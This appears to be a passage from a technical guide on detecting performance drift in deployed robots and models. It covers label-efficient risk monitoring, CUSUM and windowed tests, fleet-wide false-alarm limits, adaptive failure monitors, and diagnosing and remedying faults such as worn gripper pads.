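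They tested the rule on image classifiers. For a network that read handwritten digits, they tolerated a rise of up to 10 points in the error rate. Motion blur and added zigzag lines were not consistently harmful. Moving the digits within the image was consistently harmful, although it arguably looks like the mildest of the three changes to the human eye. On photographs with three levels of artificial fog, only the densest fog consistently did enough harm to cause an alarm.

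The rule depends on the size of the loss, not its cause, so a doubled failure rate would count as harmful even if the only cause was a larger share of glossy boxes. The rule is reasonable for deciding whether to act, but it doesn't help in choosing what to do.

### Correct machine-made labels with a few true ones

The rule needs outcome labels, which may be expensive. Prediction-powered risk monitoring, which Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) present in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, gets most of its labels from a model and uses a few true ones to correct the model's errors:

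estimated risk = model's estimate on unlabelled episodes + (true risk − model's estimate, both on labelled episodes)

Suppose a model watches video of the picking robot and flags 28 of 800 picks as failures, or 3.5%. Staff inspect another 200 picks and find 5 failures, or 2.5%, but the model flags 8 of these, or 4%. The model therefore overestimates the failure rate by 1.5 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 3.5 − 1.5 = 2.0%.

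If the labelled picks are a random sample of the same work, the correction removes the model's bias on average, however poor the model is. If staff inspect only picks that look suspicious, the correction will be wrong. A poor model can also make the estimate less precise, so Zhang and colleagues multiply both of the model's terms by a weight η, calculated from earlier data. If the model's labels are unrelated to the true ones, η falls towards zero and only the true labels count.

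The gain depends on how closely the two sets of labels agree. If the video model catches 70% of failures and 70% of its flags are right, the correlation between its labels and the true ones is about 0.7. With the best weight, 50 labelled picks out of 1,000 would be about as informative as 94 labelled picks without the video model.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on image classification, question answering by a language model, and a signal-processing task in telecommunications. They did not test it on robots, which they mention as a future application. In the image and language tests, the monitor received one true label and 15 unlabelled examples at each step.

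In the image test, noise gradually built up in the photographs, and the risk passed the limit at step 600. The new method raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which used only the true labels. In the language test, the risk passed the limit at step 280, and the new method raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's method. The new method's delay was 20% shorter in the image test and 12% shorter in the language test. More accurate labelling models led to earlier alarms, on average at step 509 with the weakest model and step 450 with the strongest.

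The main settings allowed a false alarm probability of 25%, which is far too high for most fleets. A stricter setting would lengthen the delays of both methods.

### Monitoring without any labels

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) monitor a deployed model without needing new labels. They train a second model to estimate the first model's error on each input, then use labelled reference data to choose a threshold that separates large errors from small ones. After deployment, the software tracks how many inputs have an estimated error above the threshold. The estimates can be crude as long as they rank most large errors above most small ones.

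The second model sometimes flags inputs that the first model handles well. The false alarm guarantee depends on the share of such inputs not rising, on average, above its original level, and nobody can check this without labels. A new black carton that looks difficult but is easy to grip would break this assumption and could cause a false alarm.

Like any monitor that uses only the inputs, the method also misses worn gripper pads.

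In tests with artificial shifts in four datasets, the method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the estimated errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. On US census data, where the shifts came from real differences between states and years, the method detected only 48% of harmful shifts, although 1.9% of its alarms were false. In Zhang and colleagues' image test, another label-free method raised no alarms during the period studied.

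A small random sample of true labels is therefore worth collecting. An error estimator could help staff decide which extra picks to inspect, as long as they keep those picks out of the random sample.

### Task-driven detection on robots

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, tested a similar rule on robots. They trained each policy by a method that also gives an upper bound on its average cost in the training conditions, where cost is a score from 0 to 1, like the loss above. After n trials in new conditions, their confidence-based detector raises an alarm if

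average new cost − √(ln(1/δ′)/(2n)) > upper bound on the original cost

Here δ′ is the allowed chance that the left-hand side exceeds the true new cost. A mirrored version of the test can confirm that the robot is doing no worse than before. If neither test is conclusive, the answer is "unknown".

In one simulation, a drone used depth images to fly between obstacles. The researchers rearranged the obstacles in a way that barely changed the drone's average performance. Their detectors raised an alarm in 0.1% of the test datasets. A standard detector based on the highest probability the policy gives to any manoeuvre raised an alarm in 100%, and another based on the policy's raw scores did so in 98.6%. Both standard detectors also raised alarms when the course became easier.

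The researchers then flew a real drone in the wind from a fan. Their detectors raised an alarm at the highest wind speed, about 5 m/s, even though wind doesn't appear in a depth image. But over ten flights through narrower gaps, the evidence didn't reach the alarm level.

On a real robot arm trained to pick up mugs, the detectors raised an alarm after only three attempts to pick up bowls. Detection can be this fast only when performance drops sharply. If the picking robot's original failure rate has an upper bound of 2.5% and δ′ is 4%, the formula gives about 2,600 picks to detect a rise to 5%.

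The guarantee also holds only for a fixed batch of trials, so an operator who recalculates the result after every pick would need a bound like the one Podkopaev and Ramdas use. Farid and colleagues list continuous monitoring as future work, along with predicting costs so that the alarm can sound before the robot fails.

### Why a lifetime average hides slow decline

Podkopaev and Ramdas's method for changing rates, like those of Zhang and colleagues and Amoukou and colleagues, tests the average risk since deployment, so slow decline is hard to detect on a robot that has worked well for a long time.

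Suppose that the picking robot fails on 2% of picks for a year before the rate starts to rise by 0.02 points a day. After d days of decline, its current rate is 0.02d points higher, but its lifetime average has risen by only

0.01d² / (365 + d) points

The current failure rate rises by one percentage point in 50 days, but the lifetime average takes about 247 days to rise as much. By then the robot fails on 6.9% of picks and has dropped about 6,100 more boxes than it would have at its original rate. The alarm would come even later, because it depends on the lower bound, which is below the average.

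| Healthy days before the decline | Days of decline until the lifetime average is 1 point higher | Failure rate by then |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100 | 4.0% |
| 30 | 124 | 4.5% |
| 90 | 157 | 5.1% |
| 365 | 247 | 6.9% |
| 730 | 325 | 8.5% |

A sudden fault can go undetected even longer. If the rate jumps from 2% to 3.8% after a healthy year, the lifetime average takes 456 days to rise by one percentage point, more than twice the scheduled test's mean delay of 212 days. This problem barely shows in the published experiments because their changes came early or grew quickly.

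### Use recent windows or restart the test

In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) test the current risk instead of the lifetime average. After each episode, they bet that the risk is above a fixed limit, and they raise an alarm when their betting wealth reaches 1/δ, where δ is the allowed false alarm probability.

A late change can still be slow to detect because the stake depends on the results so far. In the paper's experiments, the stake is zero as long as the average loss is below the limit. The total therefore does not fall during a healthy year, but if the average covers the whole year, serious betting on the picking robot's decline would start only around day 247.

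Averaging over a recent window solves this. Timans and colleagues used windows of 50 observations in two experiments. That would be too short for the picking robot, because 50 picks at a 3% failure rate contain only one or two failures on average. A window of several thousand picks would be better.

They warn that windows make false alarms more likely if the recent data are misleading. The cap on false alarms still holds if the window only sets the stake, because each stake depends only on earlier picks. But if the software also drops old bets from the total, every new window is another chance of a false alarm.

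One of their datasets describes a naval gas turbine whose compressor slowly deteriorates, much as a robot's parts wear. A model trained on the healthy turbine therefore becomes less accurate. As the decay worsened, the monitor eventually rejected every setting of the model it was checking.

Separate windows are simpler. At the end of each month, the operator could calculate the failure rate for that month's 30,000 picks. During the slow decline, a 30-day average is 15 days behind the current rate, so it has risen by one point after 65 days. If each monthly check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one over 12 months is about 11%. Limiting the chance for the whole year to 1% widens the margin at each check from about 0.23 to 0.31 points, which delays detection by only about four days, plus any wait for the end of the month.

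The software can also start a new test at every episode and raise an alarm as soon as any of the tests does. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a 1971 result by Lorden for this approach. If each test's probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ episodes. With δ at one in a million, that is at least a million picks, or 2.7 years. Lorden's proof assumed independent data with a fixed distribution and the same test at every start. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) removes both conditions.

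In *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation*, Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) start a new confidence range at every step and raise an alarm when the ranges no longer share a common value. Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, apply this method to a deployed model with only a few true labels. But both methods test for any change, so with enough data they can raise an alarm about a harmless change or even an improvement.

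CUSUM restarts too, because its sum returns to zero after good runs. The operator can build in a tolerance by setting CUSUM's healthy rate to 3% instead of 2% and its target rate to 4%. With the same limit of 13.9, the alarm in the slow decline then comes near day 95 instead of near day 42, however long the robot was healthy beforehand. In exchange, a robot that stays at or below 3% goes at least 1.09 million picks on average before a false alarm.

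### Set limits for a whole fleet

Suppose a fleet has 500 robots with 6 joint monitors each, or 3,000 monitors in all. If each monitor has a 1% chance of a false alarm in a year, the operator can expect about 30 false alarms a year.

To keep the whole fleet's chance of a false alarm at 1%, each monitor's chance must be 0.01/3,000, or 1 in 300,000. For a martingale that starts at 1, the alarm limit must therefore rise from 100 to 300,000. The table shows the effect on the guessing test by Luo and colleagues, where each right guess multiplies the total by 1.462. It assumes that each monitor restarts once a year and that the change comes soon after a restart.

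| Goal for 3,000 monitors | Limit for each monitor | Fewest episodes to an alarm | Typical delay if 80% of guesses are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At most 30 false alarms a year on average | 100 | 13 | 26 |
| At most 3 a year on average | 1,000 | 19 | 38 |
| At most a 1% yearly chance of any | 300,000 | 34 | 70 |

Making the limit 3,000 times as high makes the delay less than three times as long, because the total grows by multiplication. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) shows that, in general, even the best possible delay grows with the logarithm of the required time between false alarms. Weekly restarts, which keep old evidence from slowing the alarm, would raise the limit to 15.6 million and the shortest delay to 44 episodes. The picking robot makes 44 picks in about an hour.

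These limits hold even if the monitors depend on one another, because the chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the monitors' individual chances. But dependence can make false alarms cluster. If a cold morning raises friction in every gearbox, a year's worth could come on the same day.

The best limit depends on how disruptive each false alarm is, so it is not always the strictest one. Thirty false alarms a year, or about one every 12 days, may be acceptable if each takes a technician ten minutes, but not if each stops a production line.

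When many robots change together, a single high limit demands more evidence than necessary. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, describe a limit that falls as more monitors agree. With K monitors and an error level α, the software flags r of them if each has a total of at least

K / (α × r)

With 3,000 monitors and α at 1%, a monitor needs a total of 300,000 to raise an alarm alone, but ten can raise the alarm together if each reaches 30,000. For martingales that start at 1 and never restart, this rule keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged monitors at or below 1%. Once some robots really have changed, the chance of at least one false alarm can still exceed 1%.

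The guarantee is weaker for monitors that restart continually. Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that a monitor with a finite average time to a false alarm is certain to raise one eventually. They therefore limit the error relative to the monitoring time. For example, if each of the 3,000 monitors receives 1,000 episodes a day and starts a new bet at each episode, a limit of 90 million for each monitor means that the fleet's first false alarm takes at least 30 days on average.

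Stricter limits also delay alarms only slightly when the robots are monitored by failure counts. If each of the 500 robots runs the original CUSUM, raising the limit from 13.9 to 19.0 keeps the chance of any false alarm in the fleet to at most 1% a year, by the bound given earlier for independent picks. The alarm for a robot in slow decline then comes near day 45 instead of day 42.

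## Keep learned failure warnings working as conditions change

Failure monitors are designed to warn within a single episode, but operators can also detect drift by counting the warnings over weeks. The count is only as reliable as the monitor, which may need to keep learning after deployment.

### How a failure monitor scores an episode

A vision-language-action policy turns images and an instruction into robot actions through many layers of calculation. The numbers inside those layers, called features, tend to differ between episodes that succeed and episodes that fail. *SAFE* (2025) presents a monitor based on this difference. One version works as follows:

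1. Each time the policy calculates new actions, software copies the features from its last layer.
2. A small neural network turns them into a number between 0 and 1, which is higher when they resemble the features of failed episodes.
3. The software adds up these numbers as the episode continues.
4. It raises a warning if the total exceeds a limit, which varies with the time elapsed in the episode.

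The network learns from successful and failed episodes, and it needs to know only whether each one failed, not when. The limit is based only on successful episodes. If later successes resemble them, at most a chosen share, such as 10%, should cross the limit at any point.

This version averaged an AUROC of 0.78 in simulation on tasks missing from its training data. On a real arm, no monitor in the comparison scored above 0.64 on such tasks.

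*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha et al., 2024) presents a monitor called Sentinel, which checks whether a policy's plans keep changing. Many policies plan a series of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again, so successive plans overlap. Sentinel samples several plans each time, measures how much the old and new ones differ where they overlap, and adds up the differences. The total rises quickly if the policy keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right.

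A policy can also be consistently wrong, for instance by stalling in one place. Sentinel therefore sends video to a vision-language model, which checks whether the robot is making progress. One model took an average of 14 seconds to respond, so this check suits failures that develop slowly. When a real robot pushed a chair, Sentinel detected all 10 failed episodes and raised one false alarm in 10 successful ones. With only 10 failures, the true detection rate could be as low as 69%.

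Both monitors are designed to predict failure rather than detect unfamiliar inputs. One reason is that inputs can shift without causing failure. *EqC* (2026) gives another reason, which is that robots often fail in ordinary scenes too, for instance because an object slips. In a simulated box-closing task with unfamiliar box sizes, Agia and colleagues found that three monitors based on image similarity raised a false alarm on every successful episode, while Sentinel's consistency check did so on 7% of them.

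### Count the warnings over weeks

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a similar use of short-term checks. Software compares each sensor reading with its expected value to reject bad readings. A moving average of these comparisons reveals slow degradation.

Suppose a failure monitor raises a warning on 80% of the picking robot's failed picks and 5% of its successful ones. The table shows how many warnings to expect each day.

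| Situation | Warnings on failed picks | Warnings on successful picks | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original condition, 2% of picks fail | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| 4% of picks fail | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| 2% fail, but the monitor's false alarm rate rises to 6.5% | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| 4% fail, but the monitor now catches only 40% of failures | 16 | 48 | 64 |

The CUSUM from the section on outcomes can count warnings instead of failures, which requires no outcome labels. However, it then detects the slow decline later because most warnings are false. With the same limit of 13.9 and a target of warnings on 7.25% of picks, which corresponds to a 3% failure rate, it raises an alarm near day 64, compared with near day 42 when it counts failures.

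The total can be misleading if the monitor has changed. The operator cannot tell from it whether the robot is failing twice as often or the monitor has become too sensitive, and in the last row the total shows no sign that the failure rate has doubled. To tell these cases apart, the operator needs the outcomes of at least a random sample of picks.

### Ranking and calibration

A monitor can drift even when its own software doesn't change. Dimmer lamps or a moved camera change the policy's features, and worn gripper pads can too once a box starts to slip. Updating the policy can change the features even for identical images.

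Such changes can damage a monitor's ranking, its calibration or both. Ranking is how reliably failed episodes score higher than successful ones. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* measures it with AUROC, which here is the probability that a failed episode has a higher peak score than a successful episode of the same task (0.5 is random guessing). The paper counts scores only up to the length of the task's shortest recorded episode. Failed episodes usually last longer, so without this cutoff a monitor that only tracked elapsed time would seem to predict failure well.

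A failure detector is well calibrated if successful episodes trigger alarms as often as the operator intended. *SAFE* was poorly calibrated on new tasks in three of five benchmarks, raising more false alarms than its setting allowed.

Suppose four successful episodes have peak scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, two failed episodes have peaks of 0.6 and 0.7, and the alarm threshold is 0.5. If a new lamp adds 0.3 to every score, two of the successes now trigger alarms. Raising the threshold to 0.8 stops these false alarms and still catches both failures, because the failures still score highest.

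Now suppose the successes score 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 under the new lamp, while the failures score 0.45 and 0.65. The failure scores higher in only four of the eight failure-success pairs, so the ranking is no better than chance. A threshold low enough to catch both failures also triggers false alarms on three of the four successes. Moving the threshold doesn't reorder the scores, so it can fix only calibration.

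### Refit the last layer after each outcome

The method in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* repairs ranking and calibration separately. Before deployment, engineers train a small neural network to predict failure from the policy's features. After deployment, the network's hidden layers stay fixed and turn each set of features into a list of numbers, z. Only the last layer, a list of weights w, keeps learning. The score is w·z, the sum of the numbers in z, each multiplied by its weight.

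After every episode, the software chooses the w that minimises

sum over past episodes of ρ^age × (average of (y − w·z)² within the episode) + a × |w − w₀|²

Here y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and age is the number of episodes since that episode. The first part fits the scores to the outcomes and gives older episodes slightly less weight, since ρ is 0.999. The second part keeps w close to the original weights w₀ while there are few outcomes to learn from, and a sets how strongly it does this. The full formula also has a small term for numerical stability. The software stores running sums instead of old episodes, so its memory use doesn't grow. Each score takes about 2 milliseconds on one core of a small onboard computer.

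The alarm threshold moves only after successful episodes, because only those can produce a false alarm. With a 10% target, it rises by 0.045 after a false alarm and falls by 0.005 after a success without one. The two movements balance when one success in ten triggers an alarm. After N successes, the overall false alarm rate is within 21/N of the target, or about 2 percentage points after 1,000. This limit applies to the rate averaged over all N successes, so the rate can be much higher for a while after conditions change.

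In one simulated suite, also adjusting the threshold after failures raised it far too high, because most failures rightly trigger alarms. The monitor then caught 29% of failures instead of 94%.

### Results on recorded robot runs

The evaluation used 434 recorded runs of SO-101 robot arms with four vision-language-action policies. A person had labelled each run as a success or a failure. Each monitor was fitted on 10 runs of one task, and its threshold was set using 5 more. The task or policy version later changed, with no signal to the monitor.

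The frozen monitor, which never updates, had a ranking score of 0.62 on its original task. The table shows the scores after the switch, averaged over the four policies.

| Monitor | Ranking score after the switch |
|---|---:|
| Frozen | 0.536 |
| Completely reset at the exact moment of the switch | 0.613 |
| Retrained on all past runs every 20 runs | 0.625 |
| Last layer refitted after every run | 0.656 |

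The refitted monitor scored higher than the frozen one for all four policies, by 0.064 to 0.163. Both scored 0.53 in the first ten runs after a switch, but by runs 21 to 30 the refitted monitor had reached 0.71 and the frozen one 0.51. On the original task, where nothing had changed, the refitted monitor did worse, scoring 0.56 compared with 0.62 for the frozen one.

A score of 0.656 is still weak. If the scores of failures and successes follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with this score catches about 24% of failures at a 10% false alarm rate. On the picking robot's first day, it would catch about 5 of the 20 failures and raise 98 false alarms, too many for an operator to want to stop the robot each time. The researchers could not measure the real false alarm rate from the recorded runs, because setting a 10% threshold requires at least nine successful runs and they had only five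 runs for this.

These changes were also very different from slow wear, because each task had its own fine-tuned policy and switching tasks replaced the network whose features the monitor uses. Operators usually know when they change a task or policy. In that case, the fair comparison is with the reset monitor, which the refitted one beat by only 0.044.

### Simulated wear and the cost of starting again

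The simulations come closer to drift. Their conditions included dimmer light, recoloured objects, a moved camera, slippery fingers and weakened movements, and each lasted 60 episodes.

| Simulated suite | Frozen | Refitted | Reset after detected drift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LIBERO-10 | 0.707 | 0.736 | 0.656 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 0.698 | 0.748 | 0.672 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 0.781 | 0.802 | 0.759 |
| Spatial tasks, new starting conditions | 0.719 | 0.752 | 0.671 |
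| Spatial tasks, another policy | 0.663 | 0.656 | 0.632 |

The refitted monitor beat the frozen one on four of the five suites, though by at most 0.05. On LIBERO-10, the main test, the 95% confidence interval for the difference just reaches zero. Another monitor, which needs no outcome labels and scores only how unusual the features look, did best on LIBERO-Goal (0.805) but worse than the frozen monitor on LIBERO-10.

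On every suite, resetting the monitor after detected drift did worse than leaving it frozen. A reset discards what the monitor has learned and starts again from a few recent episodes. Better detection would not solve this, because even resetting only the last layer at the exact moment of each change lowered the refitted monitor's score by 0.020 to 0.094. On the real arms, a complete reset helped, probably because the old monitor had learned the features of a different network.

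Under simulated wear, refitting raised the ranking score by 0.030 and 0.046 on the two suites with slippery fingers but lowered it by about 0.01 on the two with weakened movements. The wear appeared all at once, with finger friction cut to a tenth of normal or less.

The overall false alarm rate was 8 to 9%, close to the 10% target, but it rose to between 19% and 37% when the light and the objects changed together. About half or more of the episodes failed then, which left few successes for adjusting the threshold.

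A robot that rarely fails leaves the monitor with few failures in memory. The picking robot starts with a 2% failure rate, whereas at least 12% of episodes failed in every simulated condition. With ρ at 0.999, the monitor's memory is equivalent to about 1,000 episodes, which would contain only about 20 of the picking robot's failures. Setting ρ to 1 would keep every failure in memory, and in the simulations this changed the ranking by at most 0.004.

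The method also assumes that every outcome label is correct. When the researchers flipped a fifth of the labels, the ranking score fell by 0.006 to 0.038 in simulation and by 0.036 on the real runs. Removing half the labels made little clear difference in simulation but lowered the score by 0.060 on the real runs, which had far fewer outcomes.

### Other monitors that adapt

According to *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, two other recent monitors adjust thresholds. *ARMADA* (2026) reportedly moves its alarm threshold after missed failures and false alarms, while *TimelyDAgger* (2026) reportedly uses expert feedback to adjust its threshold for human takeover. If a monitor's scores no longer rank riskier situations above safer ones, changing the threshold can't fix the ranking.

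*FARM* (Pei, Luo and colleagues, 2026) does change the ranking. Its monitor is a small network, with 33,985 parameters, that takes the internal state of a fixed world model as input. In a new setting, an operator can keep the network unchanged or refit it on a batch of labelled runs. Refitting this way lets the operator test the new version before using it, but someone first has to notice the change and collect the runs.

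Several monitors update continuously. *AdaptNC* (2026) adjusts both its score and its threshold using a store of recent data. Lin, Kaur and colleagues (2025) predict safety violations from forecast movements and keep updating both the predictor and the threshold. The work most relevant to ageing robots is by Levy, Verstaevel and colleagues (2026), who refit a small fault detector for mobile robots as new data arrive. The detector recovered after mechanical wear that was absent from its training data. These monitors predict different things on different robots, so their results do not show which is best.

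Continuous updating makes a monitor less useful for detecting drift. Its scores and threshold adjust to the robot's current condition, so this month's warnings are not comparable with last year's, as with a rolling reference. An operator can avoid this by running a frozen copy alongside the refitted monitor, which adds about 1 millisecond per score on the same small computer. The operator then uses the refitted monitor for warnings during each episode and compares the frozen copy's warning counts over months.

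## Find the cause of an alarm and act on it

When the picking robot's CUSUM raises an alarm near day 42, the operator knows that the failure rate has probably risen from 2% to about 2.8%, but not why. A sensible order of work is:

1. Check that the data behind the alarm are sound.
2. Limit the robot's speed, tasks or working area if the risk warrants it.
3. Find the cause.
4. Repair it.
5. Test the robot again.
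6. Decide whether the monitor needs new reference data.

If the robot could hurt someone, operators should first limit what it can do. In every case, they should save the recent images, readings and settings before anyone cleans or adjusts anything.

### Check the data and limit the risk

A faulty scale can make good picks look like failures. The operator can test the scale with a box of known weight, count the picks that have no label, and ask whether staff have changed how they log problems. The operator can also check the maintenance log, since a recalibrated sensor or a new part shifts the data too.

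Drift detectors can raise many alarms that have no matching event. In *Labelling Drifts in a Fault Detection System for Wind Turbine Maintenance*, Martinez, Viles and Cabrejas (2021) had four experts mark changes in three years of data from 98 turbines, then ran ten drift detectors. CUSUM found 82% of the marked changes, but only 41% of its alarms matched one. For the most precise detector, 57% of alarms matched a marked change, but it found only 32% of the changes.

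If we assume each failed pick costs $10, eight extra failures a day cost $80, so the picking robot can keep working during the diagnosis. A mobile robot that slips on a dusty floor near people needs restrictions immediately. If dust halves its wheels' grip, its braking distance doubles, and driving 29% slower restores the original distance. An operator can also send heavy boxes to another robot or close an aisle. The log should record these restrictions, because a slower arm drops fewer boxes and the lower count could be mistaken for a recovery.

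### Diagnose the picking robot

Video of failed picks narrows down the possible causes of an alarm. *ProTracer* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed robot episodes, looks for the earliest moment after which the robot never recovers. If the fingers come down beside the box, the camera or its calibration is a likely cause. If they close in the right place but the box slips out during the lift, the grip is a more likely cause.

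Next, the operator can replay stored reference images through the current software and compare the proposed grasps with the original ones. If the same images now produce different grasps, the software has changed, provided that any random numbers the policy uses are the same in both runs. *Physical AI* points out that replay cannot show how a changed policy would have performed, because different actions would have led to different later images. Replay also misses changes in the camera's firmware, because stored images bypass the camera.

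The operator then views the fixed marker, compares the robot with its peers and swaps the gripper pads. The table shows the typical results for four causes.

| Check | Camera | Gripper pads | New products | Robot software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay reference images | Same grasps | Same grasps | Same grasps | Often different grasps |
| View the fixed marker | Marker has moved or looks hazy | No change | No change | No change |
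| Compare with other robots | Only this robot is worse | Only robots with worn pads are worse | All robots that handle the products are worse | Robots with the same version are worse |
| Fit new pads | No improvement | Fewer slips | Fewer slips only if the products are slippery | Usually no improvement |

Suppose the box slips during the lift in 36 of 50 failed picks. Replay gives the same grasps, the marker is within one pixel of its usual place, and nine other robots with newer pads still fail on about 2% of the same products. The gripper is now the most likely cause. A technician closes it on a standard box with a fixed force and pulls the box with a spring gauge. The box slips at 12 N with the old pads and at 18 N with new ones, so the old pads have lost a third of their friction.

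This takes minutes, but using ordinary picks takes longer. To have an 80% chance of confirming a fall from 2.8% to 2% with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the operator needs about 4,500 picks for each set of pads. Counting failed first attempts instead reduces this to about 2,400, assuming, as before, that the two attempts at each box fail independently.

### When the readings do not identify the cause

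The sensor with the most abnormal readings may not be the faulty one. Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (*When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, 2026) simulated 37 sensor faults on a four-legged robot. Picking the sensor with the most abnormal readings identified only 8 of the faults, probably because one bad sensor disturbs the whole gait, which makes the readings of healthy sensors abnormal too.

The paper's own method identified 27. It approximates the policy's actions as a regular walking rhythm plus a separate contribution from each sensor. When an action is abnormal, the method compares those contributions with healthy ones from the same point in the stride and picks the sensor that best explains the difference.

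Correcting that sensor's readings raised the number of successful walks from 259 to 429 out of 640. But the researchers had selected ten of the faults partly because the method did well on them in early tests. On the other repaired faults, successful walks rose only from 167 to 210 out of 352. The researchers did not test the method on a physical robot.

Slow drift is also harder to classify than other faults. *AURORA* (2025), which automatically sorts the causes of degraded control, was right in 91% of all cases but in 84% of slow-drift cases, which can resemble noise. A wrong first diagnosis often became apparent when the remedy did not fully work, which prompted a second round.

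An alarm may have two causes. *Which Hand Was Late?* (2026) replayed 386 blocked attempts by a two-handed robot with different corrections. Treating each failure as having a single cause repaired 211 of them within two tries. The replays repaired 297 when they made one check, applied the matching correction, and then applied both corrections if that failed. If new pads bring the picking robot's failure rate down only from 2.8% to 2.4%, the operator should keep looking for another cause.

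### Choose the remedy

The right fix for a bad grasp depends on its cause. *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) notes that a small correction may be enough if motor noise caused the error, while a failed motor may require repairing or replacing the robot.

| Remedy | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | The lens is hazy or the pads are dusty | The dirt returns |
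| Recalibration | A sensor has shifted but is now firmly fixed | It hides a mount that is still slipping |
| Replacement | A part is worn, cracked or failing | The new part needs its own calibration |
| Retraining | The robot senses a new product correctly but handles it badly | The policy learns to compensate for a fault, or gets worse at old tasks |
| Earlier software version | The old version does better on the same robot and the same work | The old version may not suit new parts or products |

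Cleaning is usually the quickest and easiest remedy to check, while retraining requires new data and much broader testing. An operator should therefore rule out hardware faults before retraining, even if retraining would lower the failure rate.

### How retraining can hide a fault

Suppose a loose bracket has let the camera turn by 1 degree, so the gripper lands 14 mm to one side. Someone collects new examples with the turned camera and retrains the policy, which learns to reach 14 mm the other way. The failure rate returns to 2%, but the bracket is still loose. If the camera turns another degree, the error comes back. If a technician straightens the camera, the robot misses by 14 mm in the opposite direction. Installing the new policy on nine robots with straight cameras would give all nine the same error.

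Retraining the monitor can also hide a fault, as with the continuously updated failure monitors described earlier. Martinez and colleagues reject continuous retraining for fault detection because the model also learns from faults. In their view, wear should not trigger an update, because the monitor is meant to detect it.

### How automatic adaptation can use up safety margin

Some robots correct for wear as they work. Suppose the picking robot's gripper can press with up to 10 N per finger and tightens its grip whenever a box starts to slip. If wear halves the friction, the force needed to hold a half-kilogram box rises from 4.1 N to 8.2 N, by the earlier figures. The robot still lifts its usual boxes and the failure rate barely changes, but the heaviest box it can hold has fallen from 1.2 kg to 0.6 kg, so a 0.7 kg box will slip out even at full force.

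Learned adaptation can have the same effect. In one simulation, Domberg and Schildbach slowed the actuators in one leg of a four-legged robot to a third of their normal speed. After about four minutes of automatic retraining, the robot usually walked steadily again, but in one run it never recovered. Although the leg was still slow, the world model's error in predicting the robot's movements fell below its level before the fault. Someone monitoring only that error would have thought the robot was healthier than before the fault.

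*Human-on-the-loop Resilient Control of InverterBased Resources Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) simulates such a problem in a power inverter, which converts electricity for the grid. A fault-tolerant controller kept the voltage acceptable after one loss of capacity, but after another loss the voltage settled at a lower level. When demand then changed, the inverter had too little capacity left, and the voltage fell below 90% of its rated value.

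*DeepInsight II* (2026) describes a similar loss of margin on a physical robot. One software module handed a task to another, and both reported success although the handover had failed. Errors in the robot's position estimate had used up at least half of the 0.20 m margin that the next movement relied on.

The operator should therefore record the size of each automatic correction and set an alarm on it. For the gripper, the alarm could go off at 7 N, well before the force reaches its maximum. An occasional test with the heaviest permitted box would measure the remaining margin directly.

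### Test software before release

In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a robot's skills keep changing after deployment. They trained a simulated two-armed robot to put a peg in a hole, in four runs of 13 rounds each. In three rounds of every run, they replaced the new version of the skills with one they had damaged by adding noise to its settings.

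The researchers compared two safeguards. The first was a check before release, which ran the new and current versions for 30 episodes each and accepted the new one only if its average score was no more than 10% lower. It rejected all 12 damaged versions. This was almost guaranteed, because they had chosen enough damage to lower the score well beyond the limit, and the measured losses were 16 to 36%. The check also rejected 22.5% of the undamaged versions on average, though some of those may have been worse, since ordinary training can also make a skill worse.

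The other safeguard released every version and restored the previous one if the score fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds. It caught 9 of the 12 damaged versions and raised no false alarms. All three misses came in one run, where it never triggered because the scores were only 9.5%, 6.0% and 13.4% below the median. In a separate test with milder damage, no drop exceeded 13.6%, so the safeguard did not trigger there either.

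Slow decline is much harder for such a detector to catch, because the median falls along with the score. If the score falls steadily by 2% a round, the median of the last three rounds is the score from two rounds ago, so the detector measures a drop of only 4%. After 20 rounds the robot has lost a third of its original score without an alarm. A steady decline has to exceed 7.8% a round to trigger an alarm at the 15% limit.

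A fixed reference would help, but a 15% threshold is still far too coarse for the picking robot. A 15% fall from its original success rate of 98% would raise its failure rate to 16.7%, which would take 735 days at the slow rate of decline.

Small losses can also build up over successive versions despite the check before release. If each of five versions scores 5% less than the one before, all five would pass on average, yet the last would score 23% less than the original. Also comparing each candidate with the original accepted version would prevent this.

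The check cannot catch worn pads because wear does not involve a new software version, and restoring old software doesn't reverse wear. Qin and colleagues point out that an earlier version may no longer perform as it once did if its surroundings have changed. They also warn that the version running when performance fell did not necessarily cause the fall. If both the old and new versions are safe to run, an operator can test whether the new one is the cause by alternating them from bin to bin on the same robot.

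### Record each robot's versions together

A policy works only with compatible hardware and software. If a new policy gives movements in millimetres and the old controller reads them as centimetres, each movement will be ten times too long, even though both components work as designed.

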